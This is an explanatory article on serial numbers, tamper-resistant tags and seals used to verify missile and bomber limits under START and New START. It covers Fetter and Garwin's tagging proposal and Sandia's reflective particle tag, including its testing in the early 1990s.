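# Unique identifiers for missiles and bombers under START and New START

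## Why arms treaties came to number individual weapons

In nuclear arms control, a unique identifier is a serial number that a country puts on a single missile or bomber and reports to its treaty partner. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to use these numbers for one class of missile in the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). The United States and Russia extended them to all their intercontinental missiles and heavy bombers in New START, signed in 2010. An inspector could check a missile's number against the list of those its owner had declared for that base. If the number was not on the list, the owner would have to explain why.

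Both treaties set ceilings on certain weapons, which negotiators call treaty-limited items. Under earlier agreements with ceilings, the two governments kept track of weapons without numbering them, because the weapons were large, conspicuous and mostly stayed where they were. This became harder when the Soviet Union began to put long-range missiles on trucks and trains.

### What satellites could count

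The treaties cover three kinds of weapons. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land and has a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is launched from a tube in a submarine. A heavy bomber is an aircraft that has intercontinental range or carries long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

Each side relied on its own satellites and other sensors to watch these forces without entering the other's territory. The treaties call these national technical means. They include cameras in orbit, radars, and antennas that pick up radio signals from missile tests. The cameras were already good by the late 1980s. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study for the US Congress, quotes a Soviet general who told a military newspaper in 1989 that images from space showed details 20 to 30 centimetres across,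 enough to make out every player on a soccer pitch.

ICBM silos are large and fixed, so satellites could count them, and the number of silos gave a fair count of the missiles ready to fire. The agreements that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in the 1970s therefore limited launchers rather than missiles. Submarines were nearly as easy to count. They need big shipyards, a high share of the Soviet fleet was in port at any given time, and the number of launch tubes on each boat gave the number of missiles. A bomber such as the American B-1B is about 46 metres long and 41 metres across the wings, and it needs a large assembly hall, a long runway and a guarded air base. Satellites could therefore show how many bombers there were, though not always which weapons a bomber was equipped to carry.

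### Why mobile missiles were different

In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union started to deploy two mobile ICBMs: the SS-25, which carried one warhead and travelled by road, and the SS-24, which carried ten and travelled by rail. By 1990 about 240 of its 1,373 ICBMs were mobile. Mobility meant that an enemy could not easily find the missiles and destroy them in a first strike, but it also made them hard to count.

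A satellite photograph of a mobile-missile base shows how many launchers are there, but not which ones. If a base is allowed nine launchers and every photograph shows nine, they could be a different nine each time. The Office of Technology Assessment described a way to exploit this, which specialists called "hot bunking". Illegal launchers and their missiles would take turns with legal ones at the same base, so that an observer never saw more than the permitted number. To detect this, the observer needed a way to tell one missile from another of the same design, which better cameras would not have provided.

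Stored missiles were a further difficulty. A mobile missile travels in a canister, a tube that protects it and from which it can also be launched, and it needs few fixed launch facilities. A spare missile in a warehouse therefore matters more than it would if every launch required a silo, because a launcher that has fired might be reloaded, or a government might bring out hidden launchers and missiles together. Counting missiles at the factory was only a partial solution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), satellites could not watch the Soviet plants constantly, and the traffic there made it hard to pick out the vehicles carrying treaty-limited missiles.

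The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) shows that American intelligence agencies found mobile missiles much harder to count than other strategic weapons. The committee reported that the United States could count deployed silo-based ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers with "virtual certainty". The agencies thought they could count deployed mobile ICBMs adequately, but the committee called the overall ability to monitor mobile ICBMs in storage or elsewhere off their launchers "questionable". The Director of Central Intelligence told senators that the agencies could neither confirm nor refute the Soviet figures for missiles off their launchers, although he judged that Moscow had not run a programme to hide several hundred or more. These doubts remained even though the committee was assessing the finished treaty,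 with its inspections and exchanges of data.

### A ban is easier to check than a ceiling

The two governments had already dealt with one set of mobile missiles by eliminating them. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, they gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the road-mobile Soviet SS-20.

In *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, Fetter and Garwin (1989) explained why a complete ban simplifies monitoring. Under a ban, a single sighting of a missile is clear evidence of a violation. A ban also ends the legal training, testing and repair that could hide illegal work. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly pointed out that once no legal missiles of a type remain, there are no legal workshops or crews that could also maintain secret ones.

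START lacked these advantages because both sides meant to keep long-range missiles and the treaty only capped them. A photograph of an SS-25 on a forest road did not show a violation, since the Soviet Union was allowed to have SS-25s. To prove a violation from sightings alone, the United States would have had to show that there were too many missiles at one time, across a very large country, without counting any twice. Fetter and Garwin thought that such a count could rarely be conclusive, and that a total that was too high might simply make people doubt the data.

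A country could hide weapons under either a ban or a ceiling, but under a ceiling the troops who would use them can practise openly on legal weapons of the same type. Fetter and Garwin proposed marking every permitted missile, so that a ceiling would work like a ban on unmarked ones.

### The two treaties and their limits

The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* and the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) supply most of these dates:

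| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 July 1991 | The United States and the Soviet Union sign START |
| 1994 | START enters into force |
| 5 December 2009 | START expires |
| 8 April 2010 | The United States and Russia sign New START |
| 5 February 2011 | New START enters into force |
| 5 February 2018 | Deadline for both sides to meet New START's limits |
| 3 February 2021 | The two sides extend New START by five years |
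| 21 February 2023 | Russia announces that it is suspending implementation |
| 5 February 2026 | New START expires |

START allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, with no more than 1,100 of the warheads on mobile ICBMs. The warhead figure was partly a convention, because every deployed missile counted as carrying the number of warheads agreed for its type.

New START had no separate ceiling for mobile missiles. It had three overall limits for each side:

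- 700 deployed ICBMs, deployed SLBMs and deployed heavy bombers;
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers, counting the warheads actually on each missile and one for each bomber;
- 800 launchers of ICBMs and SLBMs and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed together.

The two presidents had planned only for the limits on deployed weapons and warheads. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a commentary the US government prepared for the Senate, the negotiators added the limit of 800 to restrain what they called breakout, in which a country rapidly adds stored weapons to its active force. A country can add missiles only as fast as it has launchers to put them on. Under New START, each side could store as many missiles as it liked, provided it declared them and kept them at the kinds of site the treaty allowed.

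### One missile, from the factory to the repair shop

The vocabulary of the treaties is easiest to follow with a single object in view. Take a Russian road-mobile missile under New START.

At the factory, workers join the missile's stages, the rocket sections that burn one after another in flight, and load the assembled missile into its launch canister. The missile is subject to the treaty from the moment it leaves the plant, but nobody standing beside the canister can see what is inside. The parties therefore agreed to presume that a canister contains a missile from the time it leaves the place where workers load it until someone launches the missile or takes it out for elimination. For missiles of this kind, inspectors treat the assembled missile in its canister as "the missile." The United States stored and moved its missiles in separate stages, so for American missiles the first stage,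 which is the lowest and burns first, counted as the missile.

At the missile's base, the crew loads the canister onto a launcher, a heavy vehicle with a mechanism that raises it upright for firing. The missile and the launcher are now both deployed. A missile counts as deployed when it sits on a launcher that is not meant for testing, training or space launches, whether the vehicle is parked in its garage or out on patrol.

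Some months later the missile needs repair, and the crew takes it off its launcher. Both the missile and the launcher become non-deployed, and Russia has five days to send the United States a notification, which is a formal message reporting a movement or a change of status. Russia's total under the limit of 700 falls by one, and the missile's warheads no longer count towards the 1,550. The empty launcher still counts towards the 800. The missile counts towards none of these limits while it is in the repair shop, although it could go back on a launcher once it is repaired. A number on the missile itself matters most in this situation, because no limit covers the missile and the other side's satellites cannot see it through a roof.

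Bombers are classified similarly, though they have no canisters. A heavy bomber equipped for nuclear weapons counts as deployed unless it is a test aircraft or is at a repair or production plant.

### Serial numbers, tags and seals

People who write about verification use the word "tag" broadly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures* defines a tag as any built-in characteristic or added feature that identifies a particular item, and gives a serial number or a bar code as the simplest kind. The treaties' unique identifiers are tags of this simplest kind. The START annex, the U.S. Department of State's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, describes a unique identifier as a non-repeating alphanumeric production number, or a copy of it, that the inspected side has applied "using its own technology". This definition does not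 require the number to be difficult to reproduce.

A tamper-resistant tag is more ambitious. It is meant to prevent anyone from copying it, or moving it from one missile to another, without leaving evidence. American laboratories worked on several in the late 1980s, mainly for mobile ICBMs. At the end of 1990, the Office of Technology Assessment reported that it was still unclear whether a cheater could counterfeit or transfer such tags, and whether they were practical for forces in the field.

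A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container or removed something from it, but it does not have to stop them. *Material Sealing and Monitoring* (Hymel 2014), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, states this as "Seals are not locks!" An inspector can read the serial number on the outside of a missile canister to learn which canister it is supposed to be. If the owner has painted the same number on a second canister, a tamper-resistant tag could expose the duplicate. Neither the number nor the tag would reveal that somebody had opened the canister and exchanged the missile inside, so the inspector would also need a seal.

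### Who marks, how securely, and against what list

Schemes for identifying weapons differ in three respects, and a scheme can be strong in one and weak in another.

One question is who applies the identifier. If the inspecting country supplies it, the owner has to accept a foreign device on a nuclear missile, and will want to be sure that the device does not harm the missile or reveal its location. Having the owner supply it avoids this problem, but the inspecting country then has to consider whether the owner has used the same number twice. START and New START left the marking to the owner.

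It also matters how hard the identifier is to copy or move. The likely forger is a government with its own factories and laboratories, which can study the mark for as long as it likes and may need only a few good copies. A mark good enough to stop a warehouse thief might therefore be too weak for a treaty.

The last is the record against which an inspector checks the mark. A number shows very little without a matching record. If the inspecting country has issued exactly one tamper-resistant tag for each permitted missile, it needs only a record of the genuine tags, and any missile without a genuine tag is illegal wherever it is found. The owner does not have to reveal where its missiles are, which Fetter and Garwin considered a main attraction of tagging. Plain serial numbers need a fuller record. Under New START, this was a shared database that listed the missiles and bombers at each site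 by number, so an inspector could question even a properly declared missile if it was at the wrong base.

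## The proposal to tag every permitted weapon

Thomas Garwin discussed tags as an aid to arms control in a February 1980 report sponsored by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In March 1987 Steve Fetter applied the idea to mobile missiles in a report for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1989 the two published a joint chapter on several kinds of weapon, including mobile ICBMs. In *Tags*, Fetter and Garwin (1990) adapted the scheme to a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, then being negotiated. That treaty might have limited more than 140,000 tanks, guns, armoured vehicles, aircraft and helicopters in 21 countries, and human inspectors alone would have struggled to count them.

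### One tag for each permitted weapon

Under the scheme, the inspecting country makes exactly as many tags as the treaty allows weapons. Inspectors attach the tags during a first round of visits or, if the tags are secure enough, the owner's staff attach them. From then on, every permitted weapon should carry a tag. Inspectors who find a weapon without one do not need to know how many others exist. Fetter and Garwin regarded a single untagged weapon as sufficient evidence of a violation, even if a citizen of the cheating country noticed it.

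Counting without tags gives much weaker evidence. In their example, inspectors visit three sites over a year and count 30 missiles at the first in January, 40 at the second in June, and 50 at the third in December. The counts add up to 120, but they don't show whether the country has broken a treaty limit of 100, because missiles may have moved between sites. A country with only 50 missiles could have produced all three counts, and so could one with 200. To settle the matter, inspectors would have to visit every site at once. This would take many inspectors and escorts, and it would show one side where all the other's missiles were, which would be useful to a country planning a surprise attack.

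With tags, each of those 120 sightings is a separate test that the owner could fail, and the results accumulate across visits. But inspectors can rely on a sample only if the owner keeps some of the extra weapons at sites the inspectors are entitled to visit, as Sabina Jordan states in *Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories.

An untagged missile shows that its owner has broken the tagging rule, but it shows that the owner has too many missiles only if all the tags are in use. An owner might keep some tags in reserve and put them on whichever missiles the inspectors were about to see. Fetter and Garwin therefore wanted tags that would work only if the owner attached them promptly, or that would show how long they had been in place. They also pointed out that holding tags back has a drawback for the owner, because each unused tag leaves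 one more missile untagged.

The parties also have to agree on what needs a tag, which is clear for a tank in plain view but can be unclear for a person. Fetter and Garwin considered identity cards with thumbprints as tags for soldiers, but noted that an armed man in uniform without a card might be a policeman or a customs officer.

### What a sample of tanks would reveal

In *Tags*, Fetter and Garwin use an example to compare painted numbers, which anyone can copy, with tags that nobody can copy. A country has 20,000 permitted tanks at 50 declared sites, 400 at each. It secretly adds 2,000 more (10 per cent), 40 at each site. Each extra tank carries a number copied from a permitted tank at a different site. Every week inspectors visit two random sites and read the numbers on 40 random tanks at each. On average, each sample contains about 36 permitted tanks and 4 extras.

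Every number the inspectors read is a valid one, so no tank looks illegal by itself. They discover the violation only if the same number turns up at both sites. The 4 extras from one site might match any of the 36 permitted tanks from the other, and the reverse is also possible, which makes 72 permitted tanks that could each match one of 4 extras. The chance of at least one match in a week is about

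1 − (1 − 4/19,982)⁷² ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 per cent. (The figure of 19,982 is an average, because the pool of possible numbers shrinks slightly with each tank that fails to match.) After *n* weeks the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.014)ⁿ, which reaches about 50 per cent after 51 weeks.

This formula compares only numbers from the same week. Inspectors could keep their old lists, but a number seen at one site in March and at another in May might belong to a single tank that had moved. Two sightings prove a duplicate only if they are too close in time for one tank to have moved between the sites.

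If nobody can copy the tags, inspectors need to find only one tank without a genuine tag to expose the violation. At each site, 400 of the 440 tanks are permitted, or 10 in 11. The chance that all 40 tanks in a sample are permitted is therefore (10/11)⁴⁰, or about 0.022, so one visit to one site would have a 98 per cent chance of exposing the violation.

This figure may be too favourable because it assumes that the extras are spread evenly. An owner could put all 2,000 at five of the fifty sites, leaving a random visit with a one-in-ten chance of reaching one of those five. Even so, inspectors visiting two sites a week would have about a 90 per cent chance of reaching one within eleven weeks, and once there they would be almost certain to pick an illegal tank. It matters much more whether inspectors can sample every tank at a site. If the owner keeps the extras in buildings that inspectors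 may not enter, they will not find them with either kind of tag.

### Painted numbers with declared locations

Fetter and Garwin also suggested that the owner might provide a list of the tag numbers in each zone before each inspection period. They meant the list for checking regional limits and did not calculate how it would affect a system of painted numbers, but this is easy to work out from their tank example.

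Suppose the roster assigns every number to one site. An extra tank at site A carries the number 00731, which the roster places at site B. Inspectors who see it no longer have to find the other 00731, because this one is at the wrong site. They need to see only one such tank, so their chance of success at a single site is again 1 − (10/11)⁴⁰, or 98 per cent. With a roster, painted numbers are therefore as effective against this kind of cheating as tags that nobody can copy.

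The owner could respond by keeping each extra tank at the same site as the tank whose number it shares. But then the site would hold 440 tanks with only 400 on its roster, and a count would reveal the excess. Even without a full count, a random sample of 40 would include both tanks of at least one pair a little more than a quarter of the time.

Painted numbers are even weaker when weapons move. If two launchers take turns at one base ("hot bunking") and share a number, inspectors at the base will always find that number where the roster lists it. To detect the cheating, they would have to find the second launcher in the forest at the same time. If nobody could copy the tags, one of the two launchers would have no genuine tag. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that repeated readings at short notice would very likely catch that launcher.

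A roster also has to be up to date, and the owner has to commit to it before learning which site the inspectors will visit. Otherwise the owner could rewrite it to match what the inspectors were about to see. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017) argue in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* that inspectors can confirm that a site matches its owner's declaration, but a tag gives them separate evidence that the weapon in front of them belongs to the permitted stock.

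Some owners would refuse to reveal where their weapons are. Fetter and Garwin thought that cryptography could take the place of a neutral judge, who would hold the roster and answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a given tank was allowed in a given zone. Richard Garwin (2001), in *Technologies and Procedures to Verify Warhead Status and Dismantlement*, described a method for nuclear warheads:

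1. The owner writes a line for each warhead, with its number, its location and the time.
2. A public mathematical function turns each line into a short code, called a digest. The owner gives the other side the digests and keeps the lines.
3. When inspectors find a warhead, the owner shows them its line. They calculate the digest again and check that it matches the one they already hold.

The owner cannot change an entry afterwards, because composing a second line with the same digest is impractical. Inspectors could choose a line at random, have the owner reveal it, and require the warhead it described to stay where it was until they arrived. Each line would need some random characters, since the other side could otherwise try every plausible combination of number, place and time until one produced the right digest.

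### Finding mobile missiles in open country

A missile on patrol is harder to find than a tank at a depot. Fetter and Garwin imagined that a country had put 100 untagged missiles in an area where it was allowed to deploy mobile missiles. Each inspection covered 1 per cent of the area, and inspectors had a 20 per cent chance of finding each missile in that part. They calculated that four inspections a year would give an 80 per cent chance of discovering the violation within two years.

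They did not print a formula, but the result follows if the missiles' positions are independent of one another and of the places the inspectors choose. The chance that one inspection finds one particular missile is 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002. With 100 missiles and 8 inspections there are 800 such chances, and the probability of finding at least one missile is

1 − (1 − 0.002)⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

The formula does not include the number of permitted missiles. Fetter and Garwin emphasised this because an ordinary count gets harder as the permitted force grows.

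The result depends heavily on the size of the violation. With 10 illegal missiles instead of 100, the chance of detection over two years falls to about 15 per cent. If the 100 missiles moved in ten groups of ten, the chance would be only about 50 per cent, because an inspection would usually miss a whole group at once. The result also depends on the owner being unable to drive missiles away once the inspectors have chosen where to look. Inspectors with satellite photographs could do better than a random search by choosing more promising places.

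Inspectors could also monitor places that missiles have to pass. For missiles on trains, Fetter and Garwin suggested automatic tag readers at junctions, with scales or X-ray machines to detect any untagged load heavy or large enough to be a missile. They thought fencing in the deployment areas was much less practical. Ten areas with 100 missiles each would need at least 2,000 kilometres of fence, at perhaps a million dollars a kilometre.

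Satellites could help identify illegal missiles if the tags recorded their own movements. If a photograph showed a missile on a highway and no tag's record placed it there at that time, the missile could not be a permitted one. But a careful cheater would rarely leave an illegal missile in the open, and an error in a tag's record could make a legal missile look illegal.

### Requirements for a tag

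Fetter and Garwin listed nine requirements for a tagging system. The most obvious is that the owner must not be able to copy a tag and put the counterfeit on an extra missile. They saw three ways to prevent copying: coded electronic signals, natural patterns such as the fibres in a fibreglass canister, and artificial features that the maker keeps partly secret. One of their examples of a pattern too complex to reproduce was glitter in a layer of epoxy, the principle of the reflective particle tag. A secret feature might be an unusual mix of isotopes in one part of the tag. Inspectors would occasionally take a few tags back to a laboratory, so a forger could never be sure of having copied every important feature. Fetter and Garwin also suggested offering a prize, before any treaty, to anyone who could defeat the design.

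Spoofing means making a tag reader register a valid tag where there is none. An owner might relay the reader's signal to a genuine tag somewhere else and send back the reply. Spoofing is easy to prevent if an inspector can reach the tag. A tag that inspectors read from a distance would have to include its location and the time in its reply.

The owner must also be unable to move a tag to another weapon undetected. A tag can be removable if removing it leaves clear traces. Even a permanent tag would be of little use on a tank's fender, because the owner could move the fender from tank to tank. Fetter and Garwin preferred to tag the turret, because a limit on turrets is nearly the same as a limit on tanks.

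A tag must not help an enemy find the weapon. Radio beacons on mobile missiles would allow satellites to count them, but would also reveal their positions to an attacker. The owner could switch the beacons off in a crisis, but the other side might take that as preparation for war and attack while it still knew the missiles' recent positions. As a compromise, Fetter and Garwin suggested beacons that each transmitted once every ten days at random. If the missiles moved every day, the other side would know the locations of only about a tenth of them at any time.

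Even a tag that does not transmit can reveal too much. Jordan noted that inspectors who kept recognising the same missile at a repair shop would learn something about its reliability. Fetter and Garwin considered identical tags, which would show only that a weapon was permitted. Identical electronic tags would be more vulnerable to forgery, however, because a forger could destroy a few to learn the secret code they all share. If each tag had its own code, destroying one to read it would reveal nothing about the others.

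To reassure owners about a foreign device on their missiles, Fetter and Garwin proposed supplying twice as many tags as necessary and letting the owner take apart a random half. The owner could then be confident that the rest contained no explosives, cameras or transmitters. But taking tags apart would also teach the owner how they work, which would make them easier to copy.

False alarms are a problem because each one amounts to an accusation of cheating. A false alarm, or false rejection, occurs when an inspector mistakes a genuine tag for a different one. In the tank example, inspectors check 80 tanks a week, so one false rejection per thousand readings would lead to about four false accusations a year. Fetter and Garwin worried that an owner might cause false alarms on purpose, then move illegal weapons once people had stopped taking the alarms seriously.

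Finally, a tag must not interfere with the weapon, must survive heat, vibration and rough handling, and must not cost too much. Fetter and Garwin thought a tag costing a few per cent of the weapon's price might be acceptable. Even if each tag cost $15,000, tagging all the weapons in the European treaty would cost around $2 billion.

They were optimistic that engineers could meet all these requirements. They thought designing the inspections was more urgent, because these would determine what kind of tag was necessary. They also warned that tags could give negotiators endless technical details to argue about, and advised using tags only where an agreement would be impossible without them.

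### Tagging a canister instead of a missile

Missiles were harder to tag than tanks. Fetter and Garwin thought aerodynamics probably ruled out a permanent tag on the missile itself. An inspector would also have to read such a tag through the canister wall or ask the crew to open the canister. The obvious alternative was to tag the canister.

But one tagged canister can carry many missiles, one after another. The owner could send it out of the factory with a missile inside, unload the missile at a secret site, and return the canister empty or with a dummy in it, supposedly for repair. Workers could then load another missile. Each trip would add a missile to the secret stock, while the number of tagged canisters stayed the same. The owner could also put an illegal missile into a tagged canister to have it repaired at a legal depot.

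To prevent this, Fetter and Garwin proposed that the owner take missiles out of their canisters only at agreed depots with monitoring equipment at the gates. Elsewhere, a seal or an acoustic sensor inside the canister would show whether anyone had opened it. They also described Richard Garwin's idea of surrounding the canister with a mesh made from a single optical fibre. Light would pass through the fibre continuously, and the tag would record any break. Technicians could reach through the mesh to adjust small parts but could not take the missile out.

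These measures would make tagging more burdensome for the missile crews. Fetter and Garwin thought inspectors would almost certainly have to be present to seal a canister, and that seals would complicate maintenance. Jordan, whose laboratory was developing tags, also thought it could be very difficult to attach and read them on missiles in silos or climate-controlled canisters, because inspectors would need direct access to a major part of the missile.

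### Hidden stocks

Fetter and Garwin accepted that tagging would not reveal missiles that were kept away from inspectors. A country could use its tagged missiles in peacetime and keep an untagged stock hidden until shortly before a war. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that hidden missiles might be quickest to bring into use if they were carried on trains, because the owner could hitch extra launcher cars to trains that already had crews and support cars.

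Fetter and Garwin argued that tagging would make a secret missile force expensive. If inspectors checked tags at every known factory, test site and repair shop, a country could not use those sites for illegal missiles. It would need a second, secret system for building, storing, testing and repairing the missiles and for training their crews. This system would have to be large, because hidden missiles would matter militarily only if they made up a sizeable fraction of the permitted force. More people would then know about the system and might talk, and an accident such as a train crash could reveal it.

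Experts disagreed about how much the lack of flight tests would deter cheating. Other countries can easily observe missile tests, and inspectors could check before each one that the missile had a valid tag. Missiles from a secret factory therefore could not be flight-tested, which in Fetter and Garwin's view would make them much less valuable. The Office of Technology Assessment found considerable controversy over whether the Soviet Union would deploy missiles from a factory whose products had never flown, with each side convinced that most experts agreed with it. Some argued that firing the rocket stages on a ground stand would be enough, in which case inspectors would have to check tags there too. A cheater might also spend heavily to forge a few tags so that it could flight-test some missiles from the secret factory.

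The cost argument is weaker for smaller weapons. OTA's *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1992) concluded that inspections and other monitoring could not detect secret stockpiles of these missiles, though they could force a cheater to use secret facilities. Cruise missiles are small, and the plants that make them can look like other light industry. Warheads are even easier to hide. Richard Garwin pointed out that even a small country has many places to put 100 of them, including mines and the basements of government buildings. He added that the owner would still have to guard them, keep records and tell some people what they were for. He therefore wanted treaties to make secret stocks illegal under each country's own law and to protect citizens' right to report them.

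### Refused inspections

An untagged missile can prove a violation only if somebody sees it, and the country that owns it controls access to the site. Fetter and Garwin expected that a cheater would always find an excuse to delay or refuse an inspection rather than let inspectors find one. According to OTA, many American analysts held the same view of the Soviet Union. OTA also noted that inspectors would take several hours to reach a suspect site even without deliberate delays. Their hosts could gain more time by reporting a fault in the aircraft or the bus, and a lie would be hard to prove.

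Fetter and Garwin feared that tags might even make it harder to act on other evidence of cheating. Once a treaty relied on tags, the rest of the world might accept only an untagged weapon as proof, and a cheater would make sure that inspectors never found one.

They answered that tags would still force a cheater to behave suspiciously, by refusing or delaying visits, tampering with tags, or moving missiles out of a base before the inspectors arrived. Jordan explained that the inspected site would have to stop all missile movements as soon as the other side announced a visit, with satellites or monitors at the gates to check that it did. Inspectors could choose a time when satellites had a good view. Suspicious behavior would be less clear evidence of cheating than an untagged missile, but the Office of Technology Assessment thought that frequent obstruction without good reason would suggest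 an intention to break the treaty and lead the other side to watch more closely.

The percentages in the tank example are therefore a better guide to how a cheater would have to behave than to what inspectors would find. If nobody could copy the tags, an owner with 10 per cent extra tanks at every site could not safely let inspectors take a sample at any of them. If the tanks instead had painted numbers and there was no roster, the same owner could let inspectors in every week for a year and still have about an even chance of avoiding detection.

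## The reflective particle tag

Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, designed the reflective particle tag to mark the first stages of ballistic missiles. The tag was a patch of clear plastic, about seven centimetres by two, full of tiny reflective flakes. Technicians applied it directly to the rocket motor. The flakes lay at random, so each patch reflected light differently, and an inspector could photograph the patch on a later visit and compare the new photographs with the originals.

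The tag dates from the 1980s, although most of the recorded field testing took place in the early 1990s. *US START TID Development Program* (Fuller, 2006), a set of slides by a former manager of tag research at the Department of Energy, dates Sandia's contract for the tag to the mid-1980s. *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and colleagues, 1994), a report on the Pentagon's tagging work, says the US government was already demonstrating the tag to the Soviet delegation in 1989. A later Sandia paper, *Passive Optical Tag for Complex Geometric Applications with Non-Contact Reader* (Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, 2013), places the tag's development in the 1990s, which is too late. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory defeated an early version in 1988 or 1989, and Sandia followed it with an improved one.

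### Why a random pattern is hard to copy

The flakes were micaceous hematite, an iron oxide whose crystals have flat, shiny faces like those of mica. When a lamp shines on the patch, only the faces at the right angle reflect its light into the camera, and the picture looks like a starry sky. If the lamp moves, those faces go dark and others light up.

Keith Tolk, an engineer at Sandia, explained the reasoning behind this design in a 1992 paper, *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*. He wrote that the work began with principles about forgery that his colleague Don Bauder had drawn up. Anyone with the same technology can reproduce a designed pattern, as counterfeiters in Hong Kong had recently done with the holograms on credit cards. Forgers can also copy any flat pattern, however complicated, and any surface feature, at least down to the finest detail an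 inspector could check in the field. Bauder concluded that the hardest pattern to copy was one that had depth and had formed by chance.

The hematite patch was easy to make, because any arrangement of flakes would do, but hard to forge. A perfect print of one photograph would fail under a second lamp, because the printed spots would stay where they were. To match every photograph, a forger would have to put thousands of flakes in the right places and tilt each one correctly. Tilting a mirror by one degree turns its reflection by two, so a small error in a flake's angle could make it light up under the wrong lamp or not at all.

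Sandia chose crushed hematite partly because the pieces have irregular shapes, which an inspector could check under a microscope. Tolk thought flakes of aluminium-coated plastic film would be good enough for most other purposes. But a government might have a tagged missile to itself for years, and Tolk estimated that some adversaries would spend up to several million dollars on each forged tag.

Tolk wrote that by 1992 nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a properly designed tag of this kind. This does not prove that copying is impossible, and the claim came from the laboratory that had invented the tag. But it covers attempts by outsiders too, since Livermore had also attacked the improved version.

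### Why the tag had to bond to the motor

To stop an owner from moving a genuine tag to another missile, Sandia used the same clear polymer to hold the flakes and to stick them to the motor, so the tag had no backing that could be prised off in one piece. The polymer had to grip the surface so firmly that trying to peel the patch away would crumble it and destroy the arrangement of the flakes. It also had to be thick enough while wet to hold the flakes up, and stable enough once set to keep them from turning. Tolk considered this almost as secure as using a random pattern in the object's own material, which would have been ideal but was not always practical, especially when the other side made the object.

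The application kit fitted in a carrying case. A technician marked out and prepared an area of the surface, daubed on the mixture of hematite and acrylic, and partly hardened it with a portable ultraviolet lamp. The technician then added a protective clear coat and hardened the whole patch with the lamp. The kit included methyl alcohol. The American commercial airlines the contractor asked would not carry it, so the kits would have had to travel to the Soviet Union by military aircraft.

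Hill and colleagues describe tests in which engineers pulled tags straight off various surfaces. This took more force than an accident was likely to produce, and the tags tended to break up well before they came away. Sandia had wanted this result, but a straight pull is only one way to remove a tag.

The tag bonded less dependably to metal than to composites. Tags on Kevlar, glass-fibre and graphite composites had no significant problems in tests of heat, cold, humidity, vibration and salt fog. On aluminium and steel, corrosion around the patch lowered the matching score by more than 15 points out of 100 in the salt fog and fungus tests. Metal parts in damp places would have needed a protective covering as well.

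### Twenty photographs and one score

To read the tag, an inspector used a hand-held head containing a small video camera and 20 light-emitting diodes, connected to a computer. There was no deep reason for the number 20. The laboratory model had 21 lights, and the engineers dropped one so that they could mount the circuit board. A reading went as follows:

1. The inspector placed the head over the tag and used a small screen to line up its cross hairs with a mark on the patch. The head had to be within about a millimetre of its position at the first reading, or the pattern of reflections would change too much.
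2. The lights came on one at a time, and the camera recorded an image under each.
3. The computer kept only the brightest 1 per cent of each image, about 2,500 of its 248,000 picture elements (pixels). This removed the background and left the reflections from the flakes.
4. The computer lined up each image with the one taken under the same light when the tag was new. It used white squares printed on the tag for a rough fit, then tried small shifts and rotations and kept the best match.
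5. It gave each of the 20 pairs a score from 0 to 100 and took the median as the result for the whole tag.

The score is a standard measure of correlation. If *a* is the brightness of a pixel in the old image and *b* the brightness of the same pixel in the new one, then

score = 100 × Σ*ab* / √(Σ*a*² × Σ*b*²)

where Σ means the sum over all the pixels compared. Identical images score 100, and images with no bright pixels in common score 0. Making one image brighter throughout does not change the score, so it mattered little if one reader had stronger lights than another.

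If all the bright pixels were equally bright, the score would be the percentage of them that fall in the same places in both images. Two unrelated tags would share about 25 of 2,500 bright pixels by chance, giving a score of about 1. A genuine tag could lose more than half of its matching pixels to dirt, cold or poor alignment and still score far higher.

Sandia had also tried simpler equipment. An inspector could bring the original prints, take new ones with an instant-print camera, and compare the two sets by eye. Experienced people did this very reliably with ordinary tags by looking for "constellations" among the bright spots. However, they could not always tell whether a constellation had moved slightly, as one might in a careful forgery.

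### The contract with BDM

In 1988 the Pentagon put the Defense Nuclear Agency in charge of developing verification technology for arms treaties. When the Soviet delegation saw the tag in 1989, none of the Department of Energy laboratories' tags, including this one, was ready for production. On 15 September 1989 the agency hired BDM, a defence contractor, to help get them ready. The contract was initially for 30 months and $3.9 million, but it ran until May 1993, with a ceiling of about $11 million, and covered 17 assignments. BDM tested tags and seals from several laboratories, designed some of its own, and studied where a tag might go on Soviet missiles and canisters.

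The first assignment was to help Sandia turn its laboratory equipment into an "industrial prototype", a version sturdy enough for field trials. The work took about 33,000 hours and cost $1.7 million. The engineers moved the computer from a desktop machine into rugged carrying cases, added heaters for cold weather, and shortened the legs of the reader head to keep out stray light. BDM drew on the specification for Peacekeeper Rail Garrison, an American plan to carry missiles on trains, to set the conditions that the equipment had to survive. There were ten prototype systems.

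BDM tested the system at its offices in Albuquerque from 1 to 7 November 1990. Operational staff took part, because the test was meant to show whether such staff could use the tag. They first made tags on samples of missile materials and read them at a workbench. Then they read tags on mock-ups of weapons in sunlight, under indoor lighting, in the dark and in the cold.

Hill and colleagues report that the participants didn't need unusual skill or long training. The system was also very unlikely to mistake one tag for another. BDM fitted curves to the scores and predicted a false acceptance rate of 2 in 100 million.

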